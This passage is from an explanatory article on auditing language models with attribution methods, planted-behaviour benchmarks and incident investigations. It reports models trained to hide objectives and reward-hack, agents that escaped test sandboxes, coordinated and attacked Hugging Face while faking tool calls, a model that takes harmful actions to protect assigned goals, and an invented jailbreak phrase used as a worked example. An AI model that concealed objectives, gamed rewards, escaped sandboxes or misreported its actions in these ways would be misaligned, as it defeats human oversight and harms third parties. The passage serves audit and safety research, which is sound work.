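Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution, which learns a ranking of components. Only the order of its scores matters, they argue, so completeness doesn't constrain them. More importantly, the user supplies the objective that training optimises, which makes this the kind of method Bilodeau and colleagues asked for.

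The first reason is weak by itself. Ranking features by their integrated gradients scores also keeps only the order, and that ranking still can't distinguish $f$ from $g$. The second reason is better, because training repeatedly runs the model with components altered and so collects evidence that a fixed formula doesn't use. Arora and colleagues show that after one training step the scores are, in expectation, equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, so any advantage must come from later steps.

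A method that escapes the theorem can still be inaccurate, as the plain gradient is. Matryoshka attribution needs an objective, which an auditor can't provide without being able to say what the fault is.

### Correlated features and retrained models

A more recent claim sounds even more discouraging. In a preprint from May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. They conclude that some fairness audits based on SHAP are no better than a coin toss. The three words have special meanings here:

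- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model's attribution for it is higher.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might have produced.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features without ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose two phrases $c$ and $d$ always appear together in the training data, and that training can produce either of these models, depending on the random seed:

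$$y_A = 0.9c + 0.1d, \qquad y_B = 0.1c + 0.9d.$$

Models A and B give the same output on all the training data. A faithful ranking puts $c$ first for model A and $d$ first for model B, so no single ranking is faithful to both. The contradiction comes from requiring one ranking for many equally good models. For model A alone, ranking $c$ first is correct, and deleting each phrase in turn would confirm it.

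Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining what one model learned and explaining what a whole class of models learns, but their audit result mixes the two. The coin-toss result occurs when two auditors examine models trained with different seeds. Two auditors who apply the same deterministic method to the same saved weights will get the same answer, and an auditor with a recorded harmful reply normally has one particular model to explain. The attributions in the preprint are also averages over a dataset, not scores for one reply.

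The instability across retrained models is real, and Caraker and colleagues report finding it in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their detailed figures are less dependable. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effect of 0.2, retraining reverses the ranking 48% of the time in one table and never in another, though the experiments may differ in their settings. The preprint also wrongly describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when integrated gradients has both. A computer has checked the main proof, but that doesn't show that its definitions fit a given audit.

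The result means that if an auditor finds that model A relies on $c$, its next version may rely on $d$ instead, even with the same training data. A filter that blocks only $c$ might then stop working. The developer should therefore repeat the tests after retraining.

An auditor who wants to claim that the training data makes models rely on $c$ needs several trained models. Caraker and colleagues calculate that if the true gap between two features is a tenth of the typical variation between training runs, no method can reliably detect it with fewer than 13 models. The test they recommend would need about 570. Training that many is feasible for a small credit model but not for a large chatbot.

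Their remedy is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and report correlated features as tied. For the two models above, averaging gives each phrase 0.5. This is a fair summary of what training tends to produce, but it is wrong about both models, and an auditor investigating model A would miss that the model relies mostly on $c$. To learn which phrase a particular model uses, the auditor has to write prompts that contain only one of them, because ordinary prompts never do.

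## Judge the record in audits of language models

Audits with a planted fault are the best available test of a search for faults, because the researchers know what the search should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high training score by unintended means. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

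In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) write that such audits rely on behavioural probes, data analysis and SAE tools. Three of the four teams succeeded, but that doesn't show which of these methods mattered, and four teams are too few to compare tools. People also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

In another 2025 exercise, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access (sending prompts and reading replies) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Access to a model's internals may therefore matter for detecting some faults.

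### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

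Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers trained it into the model using either chat transcripts that demonstrate it or 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess to it, either by having the model imitate cleaned-up replies alone or by penalising confessions as well. Adding the penalty made the models more secretive.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if a separate model judged any of them correct. These are some of the overall results:

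| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts with the start of the reply already written | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
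| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Each uses a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs, then returns all the replies at once. The underlying techniques gave no benefit when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

How the researchers trained the model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger kind. On the second group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than no tool, and none improved the result by more than 2.1 percentage points.

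Much of the best tool's lead comes from the document-trained models, where it succeeded in 82.6–86.6% of audits. The tool has a model continue raw text, and these models were trained on 40,000 documents about their own behaviour, so they may have been reproducing their training data. No such documents would exist for a fault that arose by accident in ordinary training.

### Inspecting activations is not attribution

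Five of the tools were white-box, meaning they read or changed the model's activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder concealment. They made little difference on the corresponding demonstration-trained models, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment.

None of the five computes an attribution score:

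| Tool | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | the most active latents at each token, with descriptions |
| Logit lens | the next-token predictions implied by a middle layer |
| Activation oracle | another model's description of the activations in words |
| Steering, in two versions | replies generated with a direction added to the activations |

Steering comes closest to feature attribution, since it changes the model's internal activations and shows the effect. But the researchers chose its two directions beforehand to encourage honesty or confession, and the tool doesn't score what contributed to a reply.

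The SAE tool ranks latents by activation, regardless of their effect on the output. In the example network at $a = b = 1$, the neurons' activations are 3, 2 and 0.5. Ranking them by activation puts the cancelling neuron second but doesn't show that it lowers the harm score by 2. The latent attribution that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used at OpenAI multiplies the activation by a gradient, which would show that the effect is negative, but AuditBench didn't test it. The SAE tool also used 50 fixed, general prompts, so latents tied to a narrow trigger could have stayed inactive.

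AuditBench shows how much can go wrong between getting a tool's output and reaching a correct finding. The same problems would arise with a list of attribution scores, but AuditBench doesn't show that attribution fails in audits.

### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave a model the tool's output in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses about the behaviour, and they asked a judge who knew the true behaviour whether individual outputs pointed to it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

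Agents under-use tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered the plain text-completion tool, they never called it. When they could write the start of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract auditing agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to misalignment the models didn't have, which led agents to pursue false leads.

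The last explanation is that recognising evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE tool returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming. These are clearly relevant to anyone who knows about the cheating, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

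SAEs helped most clearly with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits without a tool and in 8 of 16 with SAE latents, which led it to ask about AI policy. However, it succeeded in 14 audits with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so these results may overstate how well all the tools work.

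The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model and may be responsible for some of the failures. Sheshadri and colleagues say that careful packaging of tools may matter less as agents become more capable. An audit can also be scored as a failure when it finds a real fault that nobody planted. Before publication, the researchers found that many of the models sometimes went on to write the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it and reran the experiments.

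Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. An agent that compared these activations inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than one that relied on prompts. The comparison requires the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, which AuditBench's agent didn't have.

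### Features that other models lack

An auditor without an earlier checkpoint could compare the model with its competitors instead. Wu and Che trained a shared dictionary of 65,536 features, which they call a reference atlas, on four open models at once. They then attached a fifth model by fitting a linear map from the atlas features to its activations. If $h$ is an activation vector of the new model and $\hat{h}$ is the atlas's reconstruction of it, the residual is

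$$r = h - \hat{h}.$$

The residual is whatever the features of the other four models fail to reconstruct. A second SAE, trained only on residuals, splits it into latents for the auditor to inspect.

The five models were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Wu and Che held out Mistral from one atlas and Qwen from another. They used fine-tuning to plant three objectives in each held-out model: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual latents by how much more active they were on replies that showed the objective than on ordinary replies.

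A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six reported runs, three for each model. On Mistral, the best matching latent from an ordinary SAE ranked 12th, and the best from a crosscoder, a dictionary shared by two models, ranked 9th. Suppressing the six highest-ranked residual directions during generation reduced the planted behaviour's rate from 100% to zero in both models.

The ranking requires replies that show the objective, so somebody must already have found prompts that produce them. The atlas therefore helps locate a known behaviour inside the model rather than discover a new one. An auditor who read the top dozen latents from the ordinary SAE would also have found the objective. The ranking compares activity on two sets of replies and is not an attribution score, so the causal evidence comes from the suppression. Wu and Che warn that suppression can make replies generic,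 which would also remove the planted behaviour.

The researchers also found a behaviour nobody had planted. A cluster of Qwen's residual latents concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. On one set of political prompts, suppressing this cluster at the strongest setting lowered the share of refusals from 100% to 64%. On another set, it lowered the share of replies framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. Replies to 100 prompts on subjects such as mathematics and recipes were unaffected, but these don't show what happened to other political answers.

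Wu and Che present this only as a difference between Qwen and the four other models. If every model in the panel shared a fault, the atlas would treat it as normal. The residual also contains much more than a few oddities. The atlas left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73% of the variation in Qwen's unexplained, and the SAEs trained on ordinary text used 2,939 latents to describe what was left for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen.

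### What investigators used after a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a given software vulnerability. The agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised in a software package store, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

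METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the incident. METR evaluates AI systems, and its two investigators and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own technical report. Between them, the two organisations make several claims about causes:

| Claim | Evidence | Made by |
|---|---|---|
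| Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked | transcripts, reasoning text and board messages | METR |
| Tasks that no model could solve drove agents to the board | which tasks the agents discussed there | OpenAI |
| Longer reasoning made joining the board more likely | comparison of reasoning settings | OpenAI |
| Training had reinforced probing of the surrounding systems | reviews of reasoning text from a training run | OpenAI |
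| The prompt and software used in production make such attacks much rarer | new test runs | OpenAI |

METR's final analysis relies on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI's chapter on alignment does not cite attribution scores or internal activations for any of its claims.

METR's investigators could not have computed scores for the main model because they could not run it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The transcripts were also often many millions of tokens long, and TracLLM needed several minutes per output even on far shorter documents and a much smaller model.

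Reasoning text has a clear advantage for identifying motives, since the agents often wrote down why they were doing something, but investigators still have to interpret it. OpenAI and METR both read the agents' reasoning and describe the motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they mostly wanted to understand the scorer, partly because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

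METR also delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR warns that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked some of their own tool calls, so the recorded command wasn't the one that ran. The cases METR found were small tests. The transcripts still showed the output that the agent received, so they remained a usable record of the model's input.

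OpenAI's evidence about unsolvable tasks is a strong correlation. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The comparison of reasoning settings is closer to an experiment, because OpenAI chose how long the agents could reason.

The claim about training is harder to establish. OpenAI found that probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model, and describes cases in which the model received a reward for such behaviour. This makes reinforcement a plausible cause, but other things also change during a training run. Retraining without those rewards would test the claim directly, and weight attribution between checkpoints could help show which changes mattered. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose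 in training, but The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

The strongest causal evidence comes from rerunning models. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that attacks on outside infrastructure could become over 100 times rarer with the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in production. The two changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, which may not be the one that led the attack.

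### Vary the prompt and watch the action

Reading a model's reasoning can't show whether the reasoning produced the action. An experimenter can test this by writing the model's decision for it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 252 conflicts that pair each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms. In each conflict, the model can protect its goal only by doing the harm.

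In the simplest version, the model answers A or B. The researchers measured the harmful answer's logit minus the refusal's, which they call the margin $d$. In separate questions, they had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal an importance $G$ and each harm a severity $H$. They then fitted

$$d \approx \alpha + \beta_G G - \beta_H H.$$

This formula explained 56% of the variation in margins on conflicts that were not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. Allowing each goal and harm its own effect, still without interactions, raised the figure to 81%. The formula attributes the model's choices across many prompts to two properties of the prompt, importance and severity, whereas an attribution score explains the choice on a single prompt.

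Next, they inserted the answer themselves and asked the model to act by calling one of two tools. It took the harmful action 98.1% of the time after a harmful answer and 3.4% of the time after a refusal. The two prompts were otherwise identical, so the inserted answer caused the difference. If $w$ is the probability that the model would choose the harmful answer by itself, then

$$P(\text{harmful action}) \approx 0.034 + 0.947\,w.$$

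If a more important goal raises $w$ from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of a harmful action rises from 22% to 79%. This calculation includes influence that passes through the model's own words, which Nguyen's prompt-conditioned scores leave out by holding the generated "Sure" fixed. Letting the two rates vary with the conflict hardly improved the predictions, so in this setting the prompt affected the action almost entirely through the choice.

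The setting is artificial, because the model acts immediately after an explicit choice and has only two tools. Jaipersaud and Creager caution that the result need not extend to agents with more freedom, and their other experiments show how much the presentation matters. They placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios, which shifted the margins towards refusal:

$$d_{\text{scenario}} \approx -7.53 + 1.10\,d.$$

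A margin of 5, at which the model chooses harm 99% of the time, falls to about −2, at which it chooses harm 12% of the time. Requiring a tool call had the opposite effect. In the same scenarios, the model chose the harmful action in 47.8% of replies when it described its next step in a sentence and in 73.8% when it had to call a tool.

The same conflicts produced much less harm when the model had to work them out from a simulated mailbox:

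| What the model had to do | Runs that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| Act, with the relevant messages open and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Infer the harmful option from the open messages | 25.4% |
| Find the messages and infer the option | 2.8% |

In 84% of the runs behind the last figure, the model neither did the harm nor declined the task, so that low rate doesn't mean the model usually refused. Of the runs that reached a decision, about one in six was harmful. The low rate is also sensitive to grading errors, since one of the researchers agreed with the automated judge on only 25 of 30 runs.

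An auditor can learn a lot from this approach without access to the weights. Changing only the goal, the harm, the scenario or the form of reply in a prompt gives a causal estimate of that part's effect, whereas OpenAI's test changed the prompt and the software together. But someone must first think of the parts to vary, and the results come from one open model.

The experiments also do not identify the mechanism. The additive formula would fit equally well if one component compared the goal with the harm or if separate components each pushed the answer in their own direction, and these mechanisms would need different repairs. Inserting the answer also does not show why the model would have chosen it, or which components turn the choice into a tool call.

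Activation patching could use the same prompts, because two prompts that differ only in the goal form the matched pair it needs, and the margin already compares two known answers. Patching would show which components carry the goal's influence on the choice.

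## Report what was found

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can still vary the prompt, but patching requires access to the model's activations. Auditors should therefore state in the report what access they had, because the findings can't include causes they had no way to look for.

### Access and cost

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities, to black-box access. White-box access lets auditors inspect weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, which can include its training data and earlier versions of its weights.

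The table matches these levels to attribution methods for a prompt with $n$ features:

| Access needed | Method | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without a phrase | 1 per sampled reply |
| Output probabilities | occlusion | $n + 1$ |
| Output probabilities | LIME | 1 per mask, often several hundred |
| Output probabilities | Shapley values | about $n$ per sampled order |
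| Gradients | gradient, gradient times input | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Gradients | integrated gradients | usually 20–300, each with a backward pass |
| Gradients and activations | attribution patching | 2, plus a backward pass |
| Activations, and the ability to change them | activation patching | about 1 per component |
| Weights | LRP, DeepLIFT | 1 or 2, plus a backward pass |
| Weights | parameter decomposition | a full training run |
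| Weights and an earlier checkpoint | restore groups of weights | 1 per group and prompt |

The rows for output probabilities apply only if the auditor can supply a reply and get its probability. If the interface returns only text, the auditor has to sample replies and count the harmful ones. With 20 replies per version of the prompt, occlusion over 200 passages then takes 4,020 runs instead of 201, and each rate still has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

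Running times also vary widely. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' tests on network-traffic classifiers, one explanation took 6.7 milliseconds with their adapted DeepLIFT, 55 with adapted integrated gradients and about 1,700 with adapted LIME. Explaining a chatbot's output would take far longer with any of these methods.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box explanations are often misleading because they can fail to identify which inputs caused an output. They also say that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's internal activations, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations, though its strength would depend on how good the classifiers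 were.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because its results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Auditors still need white-box access to locate a fault inside the model, but it doesn't make every score more accurate. When researchers hid malicious instructions in long documents, using the gradient to find them was less reliable than trying each passage alone.

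Outside auditors of leading models had mostly black-box access when Casper and colleagues wrote. In 2026, METR's investigators at OpenAI could not run the main model, so they could not use any of the methods in the table on it. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will give auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit provision doesn't mention gradients, activations or weights.

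### The checklist for a harmful reply

Sarpong and Commey designed their ten-item checklist so that another researcher could reproduce an attribution and judge whether it suits the question. They offer it as a proposal and regard attribution for large language models as an open problem, so it needs some additions for a chatbot. Here is a version for a harmful reply:

| Item | What the auditor reports |
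|---|---|
| Model and output | exact model version, system prompt, user prompt and reply; the token or passage; the logit, log-probability or difference explained |
| Features | tokens, phrases, sentences or components; whether the published scores keep their signs, and any rescaling |
| Baseline | the reference input and the reason for choosing it |
| Meaning of absence | what replaces a missing feature; whether the model's own words and any expert routing stay fixed |
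| Path or sampling | number of points, masks or orders |
| Guarantees | for example, whether the scores should sum to the change in output |
| Numerical error | the completeness gap, random seeds and variation between repeated runs |
| Randomisation test | how the scores changed when random weights replaced the trained ones |
| Faithfulness and stability | at least one test of each, with the pass mark chosen beforehand |
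| Known weaknesses | saturation, redundant phrases, correlated words or anything else likely to affect this case |

Most entries need only a line. One of Sarpong and Commey's examples uses integrated gradients, with 200 points along the path, to explain an image classifier. In the entry for numerical error, they report that the scores are within 1% of those from 2,000 points. In the last entry of another example, for a credit model, they warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the method understates their joint effect.

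A method's name alone does not identify what the auditor did. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed how LIME sampled its inputs, LIME's measured faithfulness changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons, including all four for the neural network. A reader told only that the auditor "used LIME" could not know which result to expect.

The auditor should also list failed tests and abandoned settings, so that readers can see whether a phrase ranked first under all ten settings or only one.

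### Four claims and their evidence

Sarpong and Commey list three claims that appear in published applied work but that attribution scores can't support without strong extra assumptions. The claims are that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying real-world phenomenon.

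The example network shows what is wrong with the second statement. Integrated gradients gives the trigger a score of 1 at $a = b = 1$, but raising $a$ from 1 to 2 leaves the harm score at 1.5. Fortunately, an auditor can often test causal claims about a model directly, since changing a prompt is much easier than changing the world. What they may claim depends on which tests they ran:

| Claim | Evidence required |
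|---|---|
| The phrase has a high score | the completed checklist, with passes on the randomisation and numerical tests |
| Changing the phrase changes the behaviour on this prompt | re-runs with several harmless replacements, and repeated runs of the original prompt for comparison |
| The effect holds on new prompts | matched pairs of prompts that played no part in finding the phrase, with the margin of error |
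| The known causes account for a stated share of the behaviour | joint removal of all of them across a defined sample of prompts |

The second claim doesn't need an attribution score at all if the auditor already suspects the right phrase.

For the third claim, the prompts should cover the range of subjects the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. Fifty rewordings of one request can show that the exact wording doesn't matter, but they provide very little evidence about other subjects.

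The last claim is the hardest to support because "share" needs a definition. One reasonable choice is to take a sample of prompts, count the harmful replies $H_0$ when the prompts are unchanged and $H_1$ when all the known causes are absent, and calculate

$$\text{share} = \frac{H_0 - H_1}{H_0}.$$

The auditor has to remove the causes together, because when either of two phrases is enough to cause the harm, removing them one at a time gives each a share of zero. If the harm needs both phrases, removing either one eliminates it, so their separate shares add up to 200%.

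The sample matters just as much, because a trigger that appears in half of an auditor's test prompts may appear in one real conversation in a million. Its share of harm in the tests therefore doesn't measure its share in normal use. A chatbot may not repeat a harmful reply even when the prompt stays the same, so $H_0$ should come from fresh runs rather than the original records.

### A finding, and a version that claims too much

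The finding below is invented, including the model, the phrase and all the numbers.

> The phrase "under archive protocol" makes Model K, version 4.2, more likely to comply with requests it should refuse. The auditors had gradients but no earlier checkpoint. On the recorded prompt, they explained the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry" at the start of the reply. This difference was 4.5, against 0.3 at a baseline of zero embeddings. Integrated gradients with 200 points attributed 2.9 of the 4.2 increase to the phrase, the highest score of any phrase. The completeness gap was 3%, and the method passed the randomisation test. The model complied in 96 of 100 runs of the original prompt, but in 3 of 100 when the phrase was replaced with one of five harmless alternatives, at 20 runs each. A colleague who had not seen the scores then wrote 200 new requests on eight subjects. The model complied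 with 124 of them when they included the phrase and 10 when they included a harmless replacement, a difference of 57 percentage points (95% confidence interval 50 to 64). The phrase had no effect on the 25 medical requests. The auditors also re-ran 400 prompts chosen at random from those that had produced harmful replies in June, and 320 produced harmful replies again. Replacing the phrase in the 48 prompts that contained it lowered the total to 278, so the phrase accounts for about 13% of the harmful replies in this sample. The method failed to find a weak trigger that the auditors had planted in a copy of the model, so low scores for other phrases are not evidence that those phrases are harmless. The auditors did not test which components respond to the phrase or when the model learned to respond to it.

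Here is a faulty summary of the same invented results:

Attribution analysis proves that the phrase "under archive protocol" causes 69% of Model K's harmful behaviour. No other phrase is involved. The model will be safe once the developer blocks this phrase.

The 69% is the phrase's share of a difference in logits on one prompt (2.9 divided by 4.2). It depends on the baseline. If the auditors had used the same prompt with a harmless replacement for the phrase as the baseline, the phrase would have received the whole difference, or 100%. The 13% share of harmful replies comes from the re-runs, not from the attribution scores.

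The other two sentences contradict the results. The method attributed more than a quarter of the increase in the logit difference to the rest of the prompt, and it is known to miss weak triggers. Blocking the phrase would have left 278 of the 320 harmful replies in the sample, and an exact-match filter might not catch a reworded version of the phrase.

### Who should compute the scores

Whoever trains a model can make its explanations misleading, so the auditor should compute the scores independently rather than accept the developer's. This also protects against ordinary mistakes and selective reporting.

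Auditors can run their own calculations without being given the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors could run any white-box analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model. Auditors could also write their code using a mock model and mock data, then submit it to run on the real ones. Or they could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

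The developer may still have a legitimate reason to withhold some intermediate results. Casper and colleagues warn that someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from products of weights and activations, and basic LRP calculates these products at every layer. Releasing only the final score for each token would reveal much less. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests, and the audit report should list the requests the developer refused.

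### What the law asks for

SB 315, a law passed by the Illinois General Assembly, requires an annual audit of whether large developers have complied with its safety-framework and transparency requirements. It does not require anyone to explain what caused a model's output. The auditor must describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, which partly meets Casper and colleagues' call for openness about auditors' access.

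Developers must separately report critical safety incidents, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. Illinois and New York give them 72 hours to do so, and California gives them 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An auditor has the same reason to preserve the exact model version, since nobody can re-run a model that the developer has overwritten.

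This causal link is between the AI system and the harm. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that, in the Commission's view, an indirect link is enough, such as when a doctor acts on an incorrect AI analysis and a patient is harmed. Article 73 doesn't specifically require identifying which part of the input or the model produced the analysis.

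Under separate rules, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and the measures they take to address them. A voluntary code of practice adds commitments to track and document relevant information, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template based on the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A provider that follows the code should check the template's fields for what it must report about causes, because Article 73 is not the relevant standard for these models.
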